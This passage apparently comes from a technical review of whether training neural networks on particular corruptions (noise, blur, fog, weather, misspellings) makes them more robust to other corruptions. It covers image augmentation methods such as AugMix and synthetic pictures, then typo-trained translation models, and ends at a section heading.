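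Yin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on all the distortions they could apply during training except one, at a fixed strength, then tested them on the one left out. Accuracy on the omitted distortion improved in 12 of 13 cases. On impulse noise it reached 90.2%, compared with 54.3% after ordinary training, whereas Geirhos and colleagues had found only 11% to 14% on the noises they left out. One likely reason is that the CIFAR-10 set contains several noises and several blurs, so networks tested on impulse noise had still trained on shot and speckle noise. Accuracy on fog, which has fewer similar distortions in the set, rose by less than one point.

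### Blur does not fit neatly

On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues found that training on noise improved accuracy on some kinds of blur but not others, even though noise and blur both affect an image's high frequencies. Accuracy rose from 72.7% to 79.1% on Gaussian blur and by 24 points on glass blur, but it fell from 80.8% to 77.2% on motion blur and hardly changed on defocus blur.

Hossain and colleagues found that training on noise reduced accuracy on Gaussian blur from 61.4% to 23.5%. Part of that loss came from lower accuracy on clean images, but relative degradation also rose, from 0.31 to 0.64. Their noise had a variance of 0.1 to 0.5, much higher than the maximum of 0.01 that Yin and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. Noise that strong may force a network to rely on features that blur also destroys.

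Training on Gaussian blur didn't help with motion blur either, although both remove fine detail. Accuracy on motion-blurred images fell from 56.4% to 50.5%, but relative degradation improved from 0.36 to 0.27 because clean accuracy fell even more. Training on both noise and blur recovered most of the lost clean accuracy, but accuracy on motion-blurred images remained 3 points below the original network's.

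A distortion's frequencies describe how much it changes broad and fine patterns on average. They omit the direction of a motion blur, the exact values of the altered pixels, and whether the damage hides or destroys information, any of which a network can learn to use.

### Training on low frequencies

Yin and colleagues tested whether training on low-frequency noise protects against fog, as training on high-frequency noise can protect against high-frequency distortions. They found that it made classifiers worse at handling fog. For the noise, they measured how strongly fog changes each frequency and made random noise with the same average strength at each one, so this "fog noise" closely matched fog in frequency.

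| Fog strength (accuracy, %) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Trained on fog noise | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

Training on fog noise lowered accuracy at every fog strength, by 28 points in the thickest fog. It made the network more robust to single low-frequency wave patterns, so the network had learned something about low frequencies, but not how to deal with fog. The researchers matched the frequencies as closely as they could, so this failure is strong evidence that matching frequencies is not enough.

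Yin and colleagues suggest that high and low frequencies are not equivalent, because most of the strength of a natural picture is in the low ones. A network can learn to ignore high frequencies with little loss of accuracy, but it needs the low ones. The structure of fog probably matters too, since real fog lightens a picture with a connected haze, while the artificial version combines wave patterns at random.

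Saikia, Schmid and Brox had more success with a different low-frequency change in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021). They took a small network already trained with AugMix, a method that overlays several random edits, and fine-tuned it on contrast changes. The fine-tuned network made fewer errors on fog, frost and brightness distortions. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, its average error on distorted pictures fell from 40.9% to 39.1%, while its clean error stayed at 11.8%.

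Here the benefit of narrow training carried over to held-out distortions without reducing clean accuracy. Frequency alone does not seem to explain this. Contrast, fog and brightness are all low-frequency changes, but errors also fell on some high-frequency noises and rose on blur. Contrast also resembles fog more directly than random waves do, because fog washes out a picture much as a loss of contrast does.

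Fine-tuning the same network on Gaussian noise and blur lowered average error on distorted pictures further, to 32.5%, but also raised error on clean pictures more noticeably, to 13.2%. Saikia and colleagues then averaged the predictions of the two specialized networks and got 11.4% error on clean pictures and 28.4% on distorted ones. Averaging two networks that were both fine-tuned on all three changes did almost as well, with 11.0% error on clean pictures and 29.0% on distorted ones. The main advantage therefore came from covering both kinds of change and averaging two networks, while training each network on different changes added little.

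### Snow, rain and the strength of a distortion

*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, January 2026), a study of traffic signs, tests whether training carries over between different strengths of the same weather, and whether more general methods help. Despite its title, it doesn't show whether training on one kind of weather protects against another, because it reports results for snow and rain separately and none for a network trained on snow and tested on rain.

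Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained a small network to classify signs, using 19,610 clear pictures. For each picture they also made a snowy or rainy copy with a second network that had learned what such weather looks like. They either chose the pattern of rain or snow at random or searched for the pattern that most confused the classifier. They made the copies at level 2 or level 5 of the five levels of weather severity in the data.

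| Training | Accuracy in the heaviest rain (%) |
|---|---|
| Clear pictures only | 57.9 |
| Adversarial changes to pixels | 54.0 |
| AugMix | 29.7 |
| Random rain, level 5 | 59.2 |
| Random rain, level 2 | 66.1 |
| Worst-case rain, level 5 | 62.8 |
| Worst-case rain, level 2 | 70.2 |

For the heaviest rain, training on light rain worked better than training on heavy rain, but for heavy snow, training at level 5 worked better for most methods. In pictures only 32 pixels wide, heavy rain may hide so much of a sign that the network learns little from the training copies. A developer can't assume that the strongest version of a distortion is the best one to train on.

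*Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) varied the strength of a single corruption and found a more regular pattern. At each test strength, accuracy was highest for models trained at about the same strength. Training on the right kind of distortion can therefore give poor protection if the strength is wrong. Some reported failures of training on one distortion to protect against another may partly reflect mismatched strengths, which a matrix with one column per distortion would not show.

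Both general methods did worse in heavy rain than training on clear pictures alone, and AugMix lost 28 points. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained AugMix without its usual consistency penalty, so they did not test the full method. They also used one dataset and a network with only two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns. Larger networks might behave differently.

### Occasional noise

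Most of the networks described so far were trained on their distortion throughout training. Wiemann and colleagues instead alternated one epoch in which every training image had added noise with five epochs of clean images. They also made the weight updates smaller during the noisy epochs. This limited exposure to noise improved accuracy on clean images and average robustness to other distortions.

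On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, occasionally adding Gaussian noise during training reduced error on clean images from 25.7% to 24.9%. It also reduced average error on held-out blur, weather and digital distortions from 47.1% to 43.2%. Training with impulse noise gave nearly the same results. These figures are averages over five runs, and the improvement on distorted images is well above the variation between runs.

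The size of the adjustments mattered as much as the noise itself, since the same noise on the same schedule could either raise or lower clean accuracy. With Gaussian noise and full-sized adjustments, clean error rose to 27.6%, worse than training without noise, although error on the held-out distortions fell further, to 41.8%. More frequent noisy epochs also tended to reduce clean accuracy while improving robustness, which may help explain why earlier researchers, who trained on noise all the time, usually found that clean accuracy fell.

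Wiemann and colleagues explain the wider benefit with an approximation. For small Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the average training loss is roughly

$$L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i^2}$$

where $L(x)$ is the loss on the clean picture and the sum measures how sharply the loss curves as each pixel changes. Training on noise therefore penalises a network whose loss rises steeply when pixels change a little, whatever causes the change. The approximation is less secure for the strong noise they used in some experiments, which replaced up to 65% of the pixels.

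Accuracy on fog or low contrast could still have fallen without showing in their averages, as it did in the results of Yin and colleagues. The ImageNet results agree in direction with those on CIFAR-100, but the baseline error is oddly high. Their ordinary ResNet-50 averages 83% error even on the mildest distortions, while the ResNet-50 of Yin and colleagues averaged 49% across all strengths of a similar set. The test images or their preparation must differ, so the CIFAR-100 results are more reliable evidence.

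### Large pretrained models

Many image models are now pretrained on very large image collections, which could make narrow fine-tuning less harmful. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, using ViT-B/16, an image transformer pretrained on millions of photographs. They fine-tuned copies of it on 10,000 images with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. Despite the paper's title, these were ordinary random distortions, not adversarial ones.

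Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3%, and training on noise similarly helped with noise. Neither had much effect on the other distortion or on clean pictures, so the experiment reproduced the failure of gains to carry over but not the damage that Hossain and colleagues had found. With 1,000 test pictures, it could have missed a change of a point or two.

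Gao and colleagues describe this as a failure to generalize between low and high frequencies, because a blurred picture contains mainly low frequencies. Yin and colleagues instead classify a distortion by what it changes in the picture. By that measure, blur and noise are both high-frequency, so this result is another that the frequency explanation fails to predict. Gao and colleagues also compared the model's features before and after blur training and found them almost unchanged, although the correct answer emerged at an earlier layer. Fine-tuning seems to have changed how the model used its existing features more than which features it had.

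The side effect on fog and contrast also persists in larger systems. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) compares image encoders (the parts of a language model that process pictures) with and without adversarial training. CLIP was trained on pictures and captions from the web, and FARE is CLIP with adversarial fine-tuning. The figures are the share of its score that each system lost between the mildest and the most severe distortion.

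| Encoder (loss of score, %) | Gaussian noise | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 33.9 | 14.5 | 31.2 |
| FARE | 55.7 | 84.3 | 94.0 |
| Robust-LLaVA | 27.9 | 56.7 | 95.7 |

Robust-LLaVA, whose encoder was adversarially trained on a much larger scale, held up slightly better than CLIP on noise but far worse on fog and low contrast. Yin and colleagues described this pattern in 2019. FARE did worse than CLIP on all three, so their explanation accounts for only part of FARE's losses.

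Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found pictures with noise, blur, bad weather and compression damage in LAION, a huge collection of images from the web. A model trained on such a collection has already been trained on these distortions, so a good score on them no longer shows that it can handle distortions absent from its training data. The researchers therefore designed six artificial distortions that are rare online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers.

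The best current models matched or beat the best human volunteers on these new distortions, whereas Geirhos and colleagues had found the reverse for ordinary networks in 2018. But one very large model, pretrained on web-scale data, still scored only 45.2% on mosaics and 24.6% on pictures with stickers, compared with 99.8% on clean pictures in 16 categories. After fine-tuning on all six distortions, it scored 80.6% on mosaics and 67.4% on pictures with stickers, while its accuracy on clean pictures slipped to 99.2%. Because it was trained on all six, it is unclear from these results whether training on mosaics alone would have improved its accuracy on pictures with stickers.

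## Image classifiers trained on many augmentations at once

Training on a single distortion often left image classifiers no better on other distortions, and sometimes worse. Mixing many edits has worked better. AugMix, the best-known mixture for images, improved accuracy on clean pictures and on all 15 distortions in the standard test, even though its developers had kept those distortions out of training. Later work showed that part of the gain came from AugMix's edits resembling the test distortions. About 60% of the gain remained on distortions chosen to differ from those edits.

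### How AugMix works

Applying many edits in a row makes training pictures more varied but soon unrealistic. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) keeps the chains of edits short and blends the resulting pictures. The method takes six steps for each training picture.

1. Build three chains of edits. Each has one to three operations, drawn at random from nine, such as rotating the picture, shifting it sideways or reducing its number of colour levels.
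2. Apply each chain to its own copy of the original picture.
3. Blend the three results pixel by pixel, using random weights that add up to 1.
4. Blend that mixture with the original, again using a random weight.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 to make a second altered version.
6. Train the network to classify the original correctly and to give similar predictions for the original and both altered versions.

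For a picture $x$ and chains $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, the altered version is

$$\tilde{x} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,h_i(x)$$

With $m = 0.4$ and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each pixel is 40% original image, 30% first chain, 18% second chain and 12% third chain. Unlike mixup, this composed augmentation blends versions of one picture, so the label should stay the same.

Step 6 uses consistency regularisation. Let $p_0$ be the network's predicted class probabilities for the original, $p_1$ and $p_2$ those for the altered versions, and $M$ the average of all three. The training loss is

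$$\mathcal{L}(p_0, y) + \frac{\lambda}{3}\sum_{k=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_k\,\|\,M)$$

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the network gives "dog" a probability of 90% for the original and one altered version but 60% for the other, with the rest on "cat". The average is 80% and the penalty, before weighting, is 0.059. It would be zero if all three predictions agreed.

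The label $y$ appears only in the first term, so the altered versions affect training only through the penalty. If a chain makes a picture unrecognisable, the network isn't trained directly to predict the label from it, although the penalty still makes the predictions more similar.

### Lower error on clean and corrupted pictures

The main test was ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by applying 15 corruptions at five strengths to the ImageNet test pictures. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same corruptions to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. To keep the test corruptions out of training, Hendrycks and colleagues used no noise or blur and removed the operations that change contrast, colour, brightness or sharpness. They also removed Cutout, which hides a square of the picture.

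For ImageNet-C, they calculated mean corruption error relative to AlexNet, an older image network, so the scores are ratios and not error rates.

| Training of a ResNet-50 | Clean error (%) | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 80.6 |
| AutoAugment | 22.8 | 72.7 |
| Stylised pictures | 27.2 | 73.3 |
| AugMix | 22.4 | 68.4 |
| AugMix and stylised pictures | 25.2 | 64.9 |

AutoAugment uses edits selected for high clean accuracy. Models trained with AugMix did better than those with standard training on every corruption, including fog and low contrast, on which models trained on noise had done worse. Combining AugMix with stylised pictures, which have the textures of paintings, reduced corruption error further but raised clean error above that of standard training.

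AugMix's gain in accuracy on clean ImageNet images may come partly from longer training. The AugMix and AutoAugment networks trained for 180 epochs, twice the usual 90 for this recipe, and AugMix also processes three versions of each image.

On CIFAR-10, averaged over four types of network, AugMix lowered error on clean images from 5.4% with standard training to 5.1%, and error on corrupted images from 29.0% to 12.5%. In one of the four, however, clean error rose from 6.1% to 6.5%. Cutout had the lowest average clean error, 4.9%, but its error on corrupted images was 30.2%, higher than with standard training.

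### Chains, blending and the penalty

To find out which parts of AugMix mattered, Hendrycks and colleagues trained one type of network with some of them removed.

| Training (error on corrupted pictures, %) | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| Random chains | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| Random chains, with the penalty | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| Blended chains, no penalty | 13.1 | 39.8 |
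| Blended chains, with the penalty (AugMix) | 11.2 | 35.9 |

Most of the improvement came from the variety of edits. On CIFAR-10-C, random chains alone accounted for 9.9 points of the 15.7-point drop in error. Adding blending to the chains lowered error by another 3.9 points, and adding the penalty instead lowered it by 2.3. Each helped 0.4 points less when the other was present, so their effects were nearly independent. On CIFAR-100-C, each helped about a point more when the other was present.

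These comparisons don't include error rates on clean images, so they don't show whether the penalty protects clean accuracy, as a similar penalty seemed to do for code models. Leaving out the penalty made results only 2 to 4 points worse here, which suggests that its absence explains little of the 28 points AugMix lost in Martínez-Martínez and colleagues' traffic-sign study.

More mixing is not always better. Using AugMix on top of mixup raised error on CIFAR-10-C from 11.2% to 13.3%.

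Robustness also depends on which augmentations are used. Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, added different operations to AugMix. Adding four operations that overlapped with the test corruptions, such as changes in brightness and contrast, left error on CIFAR-10-C at 10.9%. Adding wave patterns of many frequencies lowered it to 9.9%.

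Using the wave patterns as the only operation raised clean error on CIFAR-100 from 25.5% to 27.8%. In the full mixture, clean error was 24.9%, lower than with no augmentation but slightly higher than the 24.2% of ordinary AugMix. Mixing can therefore offset most of the clean accuracy lost to a narrow augmentation.

### Measuring similarity to the test

AugMix can produce pictures that resemble the test corruptions even when those corruptions are kept out of training. For example, several overlaid copies of a picture, each shifted by a different amount, look much like motion blur. In a small experiment, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, 2021) found that training on overlaid geometric edits improved accuracy on motion blur, but overlaid colour edits did not.

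AugMix's results on ImageNet-C fit this explanation. Its largest improvements were on low contrast, where its error relative to AlexNet's fell from 79% to 58%, and motion blur, where it fell from 84% to 66%. One of AugMix's nine operations still stretches a picture's contrast automatically.

Mintun and colleagues then tested the idea more widely. They took every possible subset of AugMix's nine operations, which gives $2^9 = 512$ augmentation schemes, and trained a CIFAR-10 network with each. To compare a scheme with a corruption, they used a separate network trained only with the default augmentation. Its last hidden layer turns each picture into a list of numbers, or features. If $\hat{f}(x)$ is the list for picture $x$, the effect of a transformation $t$ is the average change it makes:

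$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat{f}(t(x)) - \hat{f}(x)\big]$$

The minimal sample distance is the distance between the average effect of the corruption and the effect of the most similar augmentation in a large random sample:

$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a, p_c) = \min_{a \in A}\big\|f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\big\|$$

Here $p_a$ is the augmentation scheme, $p_c$ is the corruption, and $A$ is a sample of 100,000 augmentations from the scheme. A small distance means the scheme at least occasionally produces something like the corruption.

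Schemes with smaller distances generally had lower error. The rank correlation between distance and error, which would be 1 if both put the schemes in the same order, was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, reaching 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur. It was lower for pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27).

Part of this correlation may arise because broad schemes tend to be close to every corruption and may also be more robust for other reasons. Adding an operation to a scheme can hardly increase its minimal distance to any corruption. But individual operations also had specific effects. Solarising, which creates bright pixels as impulse noise does, brought schemes closer to impulse noise but not to motion blur, while sideways shifts did the reverse.

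### Why a few similar examples are enough

A made-up example with two features shows why the minimum can be more useful than the average. Suppose impulse noise has an average effect of (10, 0). Of 100 augmentations, 99 have the effect (0, 10) and one has the effect (10, 1), so the average augmentation is at (0.1, 9.91). Including the one similar augmentation reduces the distance from the noise to the average augmentation only from 14.1 to 14.0, but it reduces the minimal sample distance from 14.1 to 1.

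Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur in different proportions, then tested them on impulse noise. Error tracked the minimum distance between the training augmentations and the test corruption, staying low until the share of impulse noise in training was almost zero. They attribute this to networks' ability to memorise rare examples. A small share can also contain many examples, since 1% of the pictures seen in 100 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures is 50,000.

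A second experiment limited how many different augmentations a network could train on. Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 augmentations from AugMix, ranked them by similarity to the test corruptions, and trained networks on subsets:

- About 1,000 random augmentations did as well as the full method, which would normally generate 5 million.
- The 100 or so most similar augmentations did better than the full method, but only by about one point.
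- The least similar augmentations did about five points worse.

Having some similar examples therefore mattered much more than having many. This is encouraging for pooled augmentation, in which each added transformation leaves fewer examples for the others. A developer can add transformations for a new kind of corruption without losing much protection against existing ones. This finding also fits the partial recovery that Risse and Böhme found when they trained vulnerability detectors on a pool of nine code rewrites, although they did not measure similarity.

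### Corruptions unlike those in the benchmark

If AugMix works partly because it resembles ImageNet-C, it should help less with corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and built ImageNet-$\overline{\text{C}}$ ("C-bar") from the ten whose average effects were farthest from those in ImageNet-C. These include checkerboards, sparkles, concentric waves and the distortion of light seen through water. The researchers set the strengths so that a network trained with default augmentation made about as many errors on C-bar as on ImageNet-C, and they fixed the selection method before seeing how any other augmentation performed.

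Every augmentation method tested did worse on the new set than on ImageNet-C. The figures below are ordinary error rates, and the gains are reductions from the default error rate.

| Training (error, %) | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar set | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on dissimilar set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default augmentation | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylised pictures | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
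| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to a random square of the image, matched AugMix on ImageNet-C. On the dissimilar set it kept only an eighth of its gain, while AugMix kept 60%. On the CIFAR-10 version of that set, Patch Gaussian raised error from 42.9% to 59.5% on chromatic aberration, a lens fault that separates colours.

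DeepAugment alters a picture's representation inside another network and then turns it back into a picture. Combined with AugMix, it had the lowest error on both ImageNet-C and the new corruptions, and its gain on the new corruptions was 55% of its gain on ImageNet-C. The broad mixtures therefore made networks more robust, but the improvement was almost twice as large on ImageNet-C as on the new corruptions.

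AugMix's gain on the dissimilar set may be an overestimate. Nearly half of it came from one corruption, a sample of "blue noise", where error fell from 68.6% to 43.2%. Mintun and colleagues suspect that their measure is inaccurate for this corruption, because it is conceptually similar to impulse noise. On the other nine corruptions, the average gain was about three percentage points. AugMix barely changed the error on sparkles and slightly increased it on two other kinds of noise.

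The new corruptions might also have been harder for any robust model. To check, Mintun and colleagues tested five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation.

| Model (error, %) | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar set |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, pretrained on weakly labelled pictures | 38.1 | 39.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7 | 53.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0, trained with Noisy Student | 52.1 | 52.2 |
| ViT-S, a small image transformer | 44.5 | 41.1 |
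| ResNeSt-50 | 44.4 | 41.6 |

Three models did better on the dissimilar set and two did slightly worse, so the set is not harder in general. These models are only a rough control because they differ from the augmented ones in architecture and training data, but a harder set would probably have raised error for most of them.

Mintun and colleagues recommend treating corruptions like data, using one group to develop a method and a dissimilar group to test it. ImageNet-C has only 15 kinds of corruption, and some augmentation methods combine only about ten basic edits, so the sets of transformations used for training and testing are both tiny.

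Yoo and Yoon offer a complementary reason for AugMix's breadth. Their theory favours augmentations that cover the area around each original picture. On CIFAR-100, they found that AugMix produced many pictures very close to the originals, as expected from a method that blends the original back in. DeepAugment produced almost none on CIFAR-100 but many on ImageNet, where it did well in Mintun and colleagues' tests.

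### Stylised and synthetic pictures

Recent mixtures also include pictures that a generative model made from scratch. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) replaced about half of the training pictures with synthetic ones. They also gave some of the pictures the texture of a random painting and used TrivialAugment, a form of pooled augmentation that applies one random edit to each picture.

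They tested the combinations on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training (accuracy, %) | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted | TinyImageNet, clean | TinyImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 77.4 | 48.8 | 62.0 | 24.6 |
| TrivialAugment | 81.9 | 65.9 | 68.0 | 39.4 |
| Stylised | 78.9 | 62.3 | 64.2 | 34.8 |
| Synthetic | 80.3 | 52.0 | 73.4 | 33.7 |
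| Stylised and TrivialAugment | 82.1 | 70.1 | 68.1 | 44.4 |
| Synthetic and TrivialAugment | 82.3 | 67.1 | 73.7 | 45.6 |
| All three | 82.4 | 71.6 | 73.1 | 48.0 |

Every method and combination improved accuracy over the baseline on both clean and corrupted pictures. The full mixture had the highest accuracy on corrupted pictures in both datasets. On TinyImageNet, adding stylised pictures to the other two methods raised corrupted-picture accuracy by 2.4 points but lowered clean accuracy by 0.7.

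Siedel and colleagues think stylising helps because generated pictures have good shapes but flawed textures, and stylising replaces those textures with a painting's. Stylising made the generated pictures much less like real ones on a standard measure of image quality, yet networks trained on the stylised pictures did better.

Accuracy again improved more on the familiar corruptions than on the dissimilar ones. On CIFAR-100, the full mixture raised accuracy by 23.0 points on the 15 standard corruptions and by 15.0 on Mintun and colleagues' set. On TinyImageNet, the gains were 24.6 and 13.7 points. The same happened with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on TinyImageNet. Its accuracy rose from 54.6% to 62.0% on the familiar corruptions, from 56.0% to 59.4% on the dissimilar ones, and from 87.9% to 88.5% on clean images.

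After 600 epochs of training with some added noise and erasing, the method reached 74.9% accuracy on the standard CIFAR-100 corruptions. NoisyMix, the previous leader, reached 72.8% after equally long training. The new method's accuracy was 83.1% on clean images and 64.3% on the dissimilar set.

The main comparisons report the best of three runs, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic. Siedel and colleagues also chose the proportions of stylised pictures partly by robustness on validation pictures. If the validation used the same kinds of corruption as the final test, those corruptions were not fully held out, even though no network trained on them.

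### The dissimilar set is not neutral

Some augmentations help more on the dissimilar set than on the standard corruptions. In the same experiments, Random Erasing, which hides a rectangle of the picture, raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 1.3 points on the standard corruptions and by 7.9 on the dissimilar set. One likely reason is that the dissimilar set includes a checkerboard corruption that also hides parts of the picture. Mintun and colleagues chose their corruptions to differ from ImageNet-C, but these can still resemble some augmentations.

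Interpolation shows the same pattern. Training with both mixup and CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another, raised CIFAR-100 accuracy by 4.9 points on the standard corruptions and 11.4 points on the dissimilar ones. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for mixup on ImageNet.

| Training of a ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy (%) | Mean corruption error, ImageNet-C | Mean corruption error, dissimilar set |
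|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.7 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| AugMix | 76.2 | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| TrivialAugment | 76.7 | 70.3 | 75.5 |
| Mixup | 76.7 | 71.7 | 71.4 |

TrivialAugment did best on ImageNet-C, but mixup did best on the dissimilar set, by more than three points. All three methods also improved clean accuracy. Mixup's result supports the evidence from code classifiers that interpolation gives some general protection, and the protection is larger here than it was for code.

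### Combinations that did not help

Methods that work separately can interfere when combined. When Siedel and colleagues added more techniques to their full mixture, some results improved and others did not.

| Added to the full mixture (change in points) | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted | TinyImageNet, clean | TinyImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Erasing and noise | −0.5 | +2.2 | −1.3 | −0.8 |
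| Mixup and CutMix | −1.5 | −2.5 | −2.7 | −2.7 |
| AugMix's consistency penalty | −0.3 | −0.8 | +0.3 | −2.9 |

Mixup and CutMix lowered every score, but these figures cover only the familiar corruptions, and interpolation had done best on the dissimilar ones. The consistency penalty, which had clearly helped AugMix, gave no benefit on either dataset and triples the number of pictures the network has to process. Erasing and noise raised the score on corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures and slightly lowered it on clean ones, but on TinyImageNet they lowered both scores.

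Softening the labels of heavily altered pictures also works better with narrow augmentation. This method lowers the label's confidence as the edit gets stronger, so that the network doesn't learn to be certain about a nearly unrecognisable picture. Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* that it raised accuracy with individual kinds of edit. As they added more kinds, the gain disappeared and then became a loss. With all of TrivialAugment's edits, one strong version of the method lowered accuracy on corrupted TinyImageNet images from 31.0% to 26.4%, and on clean ones from 65.4% to 64.0%.

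Occasional noise combined more successfully with AugMix. Wiemann and colleagues, who alternated five clean epochs with one noisy epoch, added the same schedule to AugMix. On CIFAR-100, adding impulse noise lowered error on clean images from 25.2% to 24.3%. Average error on corrupted images fell from 34.6% to 33.9%, excluding the noise corruptions, which overlap with the training noise. AugMix alone had already lowered this error from 47.1% to 34.6%, so the noise added little to its robustness.

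Results from ordinary photographs may not apply to specialised pictures. *AGVBench* (2026), a test of systems that identify people by their veins, trained five networks with each of five augmentations: flips, rotations, shifts, noise and Cutout. In 24 of the 25 combinations, it reports lower accuracy on corrupted pictures than without augmentation. For one network, rotation lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 62.8%. In a separate experiment, combining different types of method improved recognition. For example, when AutoAugment was combined with label smoothing, which makes all training labels slightly less certain, accuracy on the original pictures rose from 80.8% to 89.7%. This doesn't show that combinations would have prevented the losses on corrupted pictures.

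Testing on the dissimilar set also revealed a problem with a newer addition to AugMix, by Yang and colleagues. Early in training, their method keeps the half of the filters in a network's first stage whose outputs change least when a picture is corrupted, and replaces the rest with rearranged copies of the ones it kept. Adding this to AugMix lowered mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 72.8 to 68.1, but raised it on the dissimilar set from 74.8 to 75.4 and reduced clean accuracy from 76.2% to 74.9%. Averaging predictions from an ensemble restored the clean accuracy.

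Yang and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe that combines stronger augmentation with better optimisation. Its clean accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 75.7% for the standard network. Its mean corruption error was also lower, at 66.5 instead of 76.7 on ImageNet-C and 66.1 instead of 79.4 on the dissimilar set. The results don't separate the effect of augmentation from that of optimisation, but they show that a model can become much more robust without losing clean accuracy.

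## Language models trained on misspelt and reworded text

Training early translation models on one kind of misspelling protected them mainly against that kind, much as training image classifiers on one distortion protected them mainly against that distortion. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, showed this for several kinds of typing noise, used separately and in combination. Later experiments with language models gave less uniform results, and some conclusions depend on how the researchers measured robustness.

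### Misspelt words in translation

Belinkov and Bisk's main model translated French, German and Czech talks into English. It built its representation of each word from the letters, so it could in principle recognise a misspelt word. They made four kinds of artificial noise, shown here on the word "noise":

- swapping two neighbouring letters ("nosie")
- scrambling all but the first and last letters ("nisoe")
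- scrambling the whole word ("iones")
- replacing one letter with a neighbouring key ("noide")

They also collected real misspellings from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays. In the "natural errors" data, they replaced every word for which they had a misspelling, roughly 40% to 50% of the words. They altered the training sets before training and included no unaltered copies.

The scores below are for French. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

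| Trained on (BLEU) | Clean | Swaps | Full scrambles | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 42.5 | 10.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Swaps | 39.0 | 42.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| Full scrambles | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.5 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Natural errors | 28.8 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Scrambles and keyboard typos | 39.2 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 18.7 |
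| Scrambles, keyboard typos and natural errors | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Each model did well on the noise it had trained on. Training on full scrambles also protected against swaps, which are a mild form of scrambling, but the reverse was not true. No single type of artificial noise helped much with natural errors.

Training on scrambled text lowered the score on keyboard typos from 8.3 to 3.1. The German and Czech scores also fell by about half.

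A possible reason lies in the network's filters, each of which combines six neighbouring letters using learned weights. If those weights are equal, the order of the letters has no effect. Belinkov and Bisk found nearly equal weights after training on scrambled words. A model that treats a word as an unordered set of letters can cope with scrambled words such as "iones", but a keyboard typo changes the set. The weights were more varied in the model trained on all three kinds of noise, which fits their suggestion that different filters handle different kinds.

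A model that always averages a word's letters, so that scrambling cannot affect it, scored 34.3 on both clean and scrambled French, 8 points below the main model's clean score, and only 4.3 on keyboard typos. Building this invariance into the model lowered clean accuracy more than learning it from scrambled words, which lowered it by 3 points.

Training on natural errors lowered the clean score most, by almost 14 points. One likely cause is that every word with a recorded misspelling was misspelt in the training set, so the model hardly ever trained on the correct spelling. Mixing natural errors with the other two kinds of noise recovered most of the lost points.

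### Artificial typos that protected against real ones

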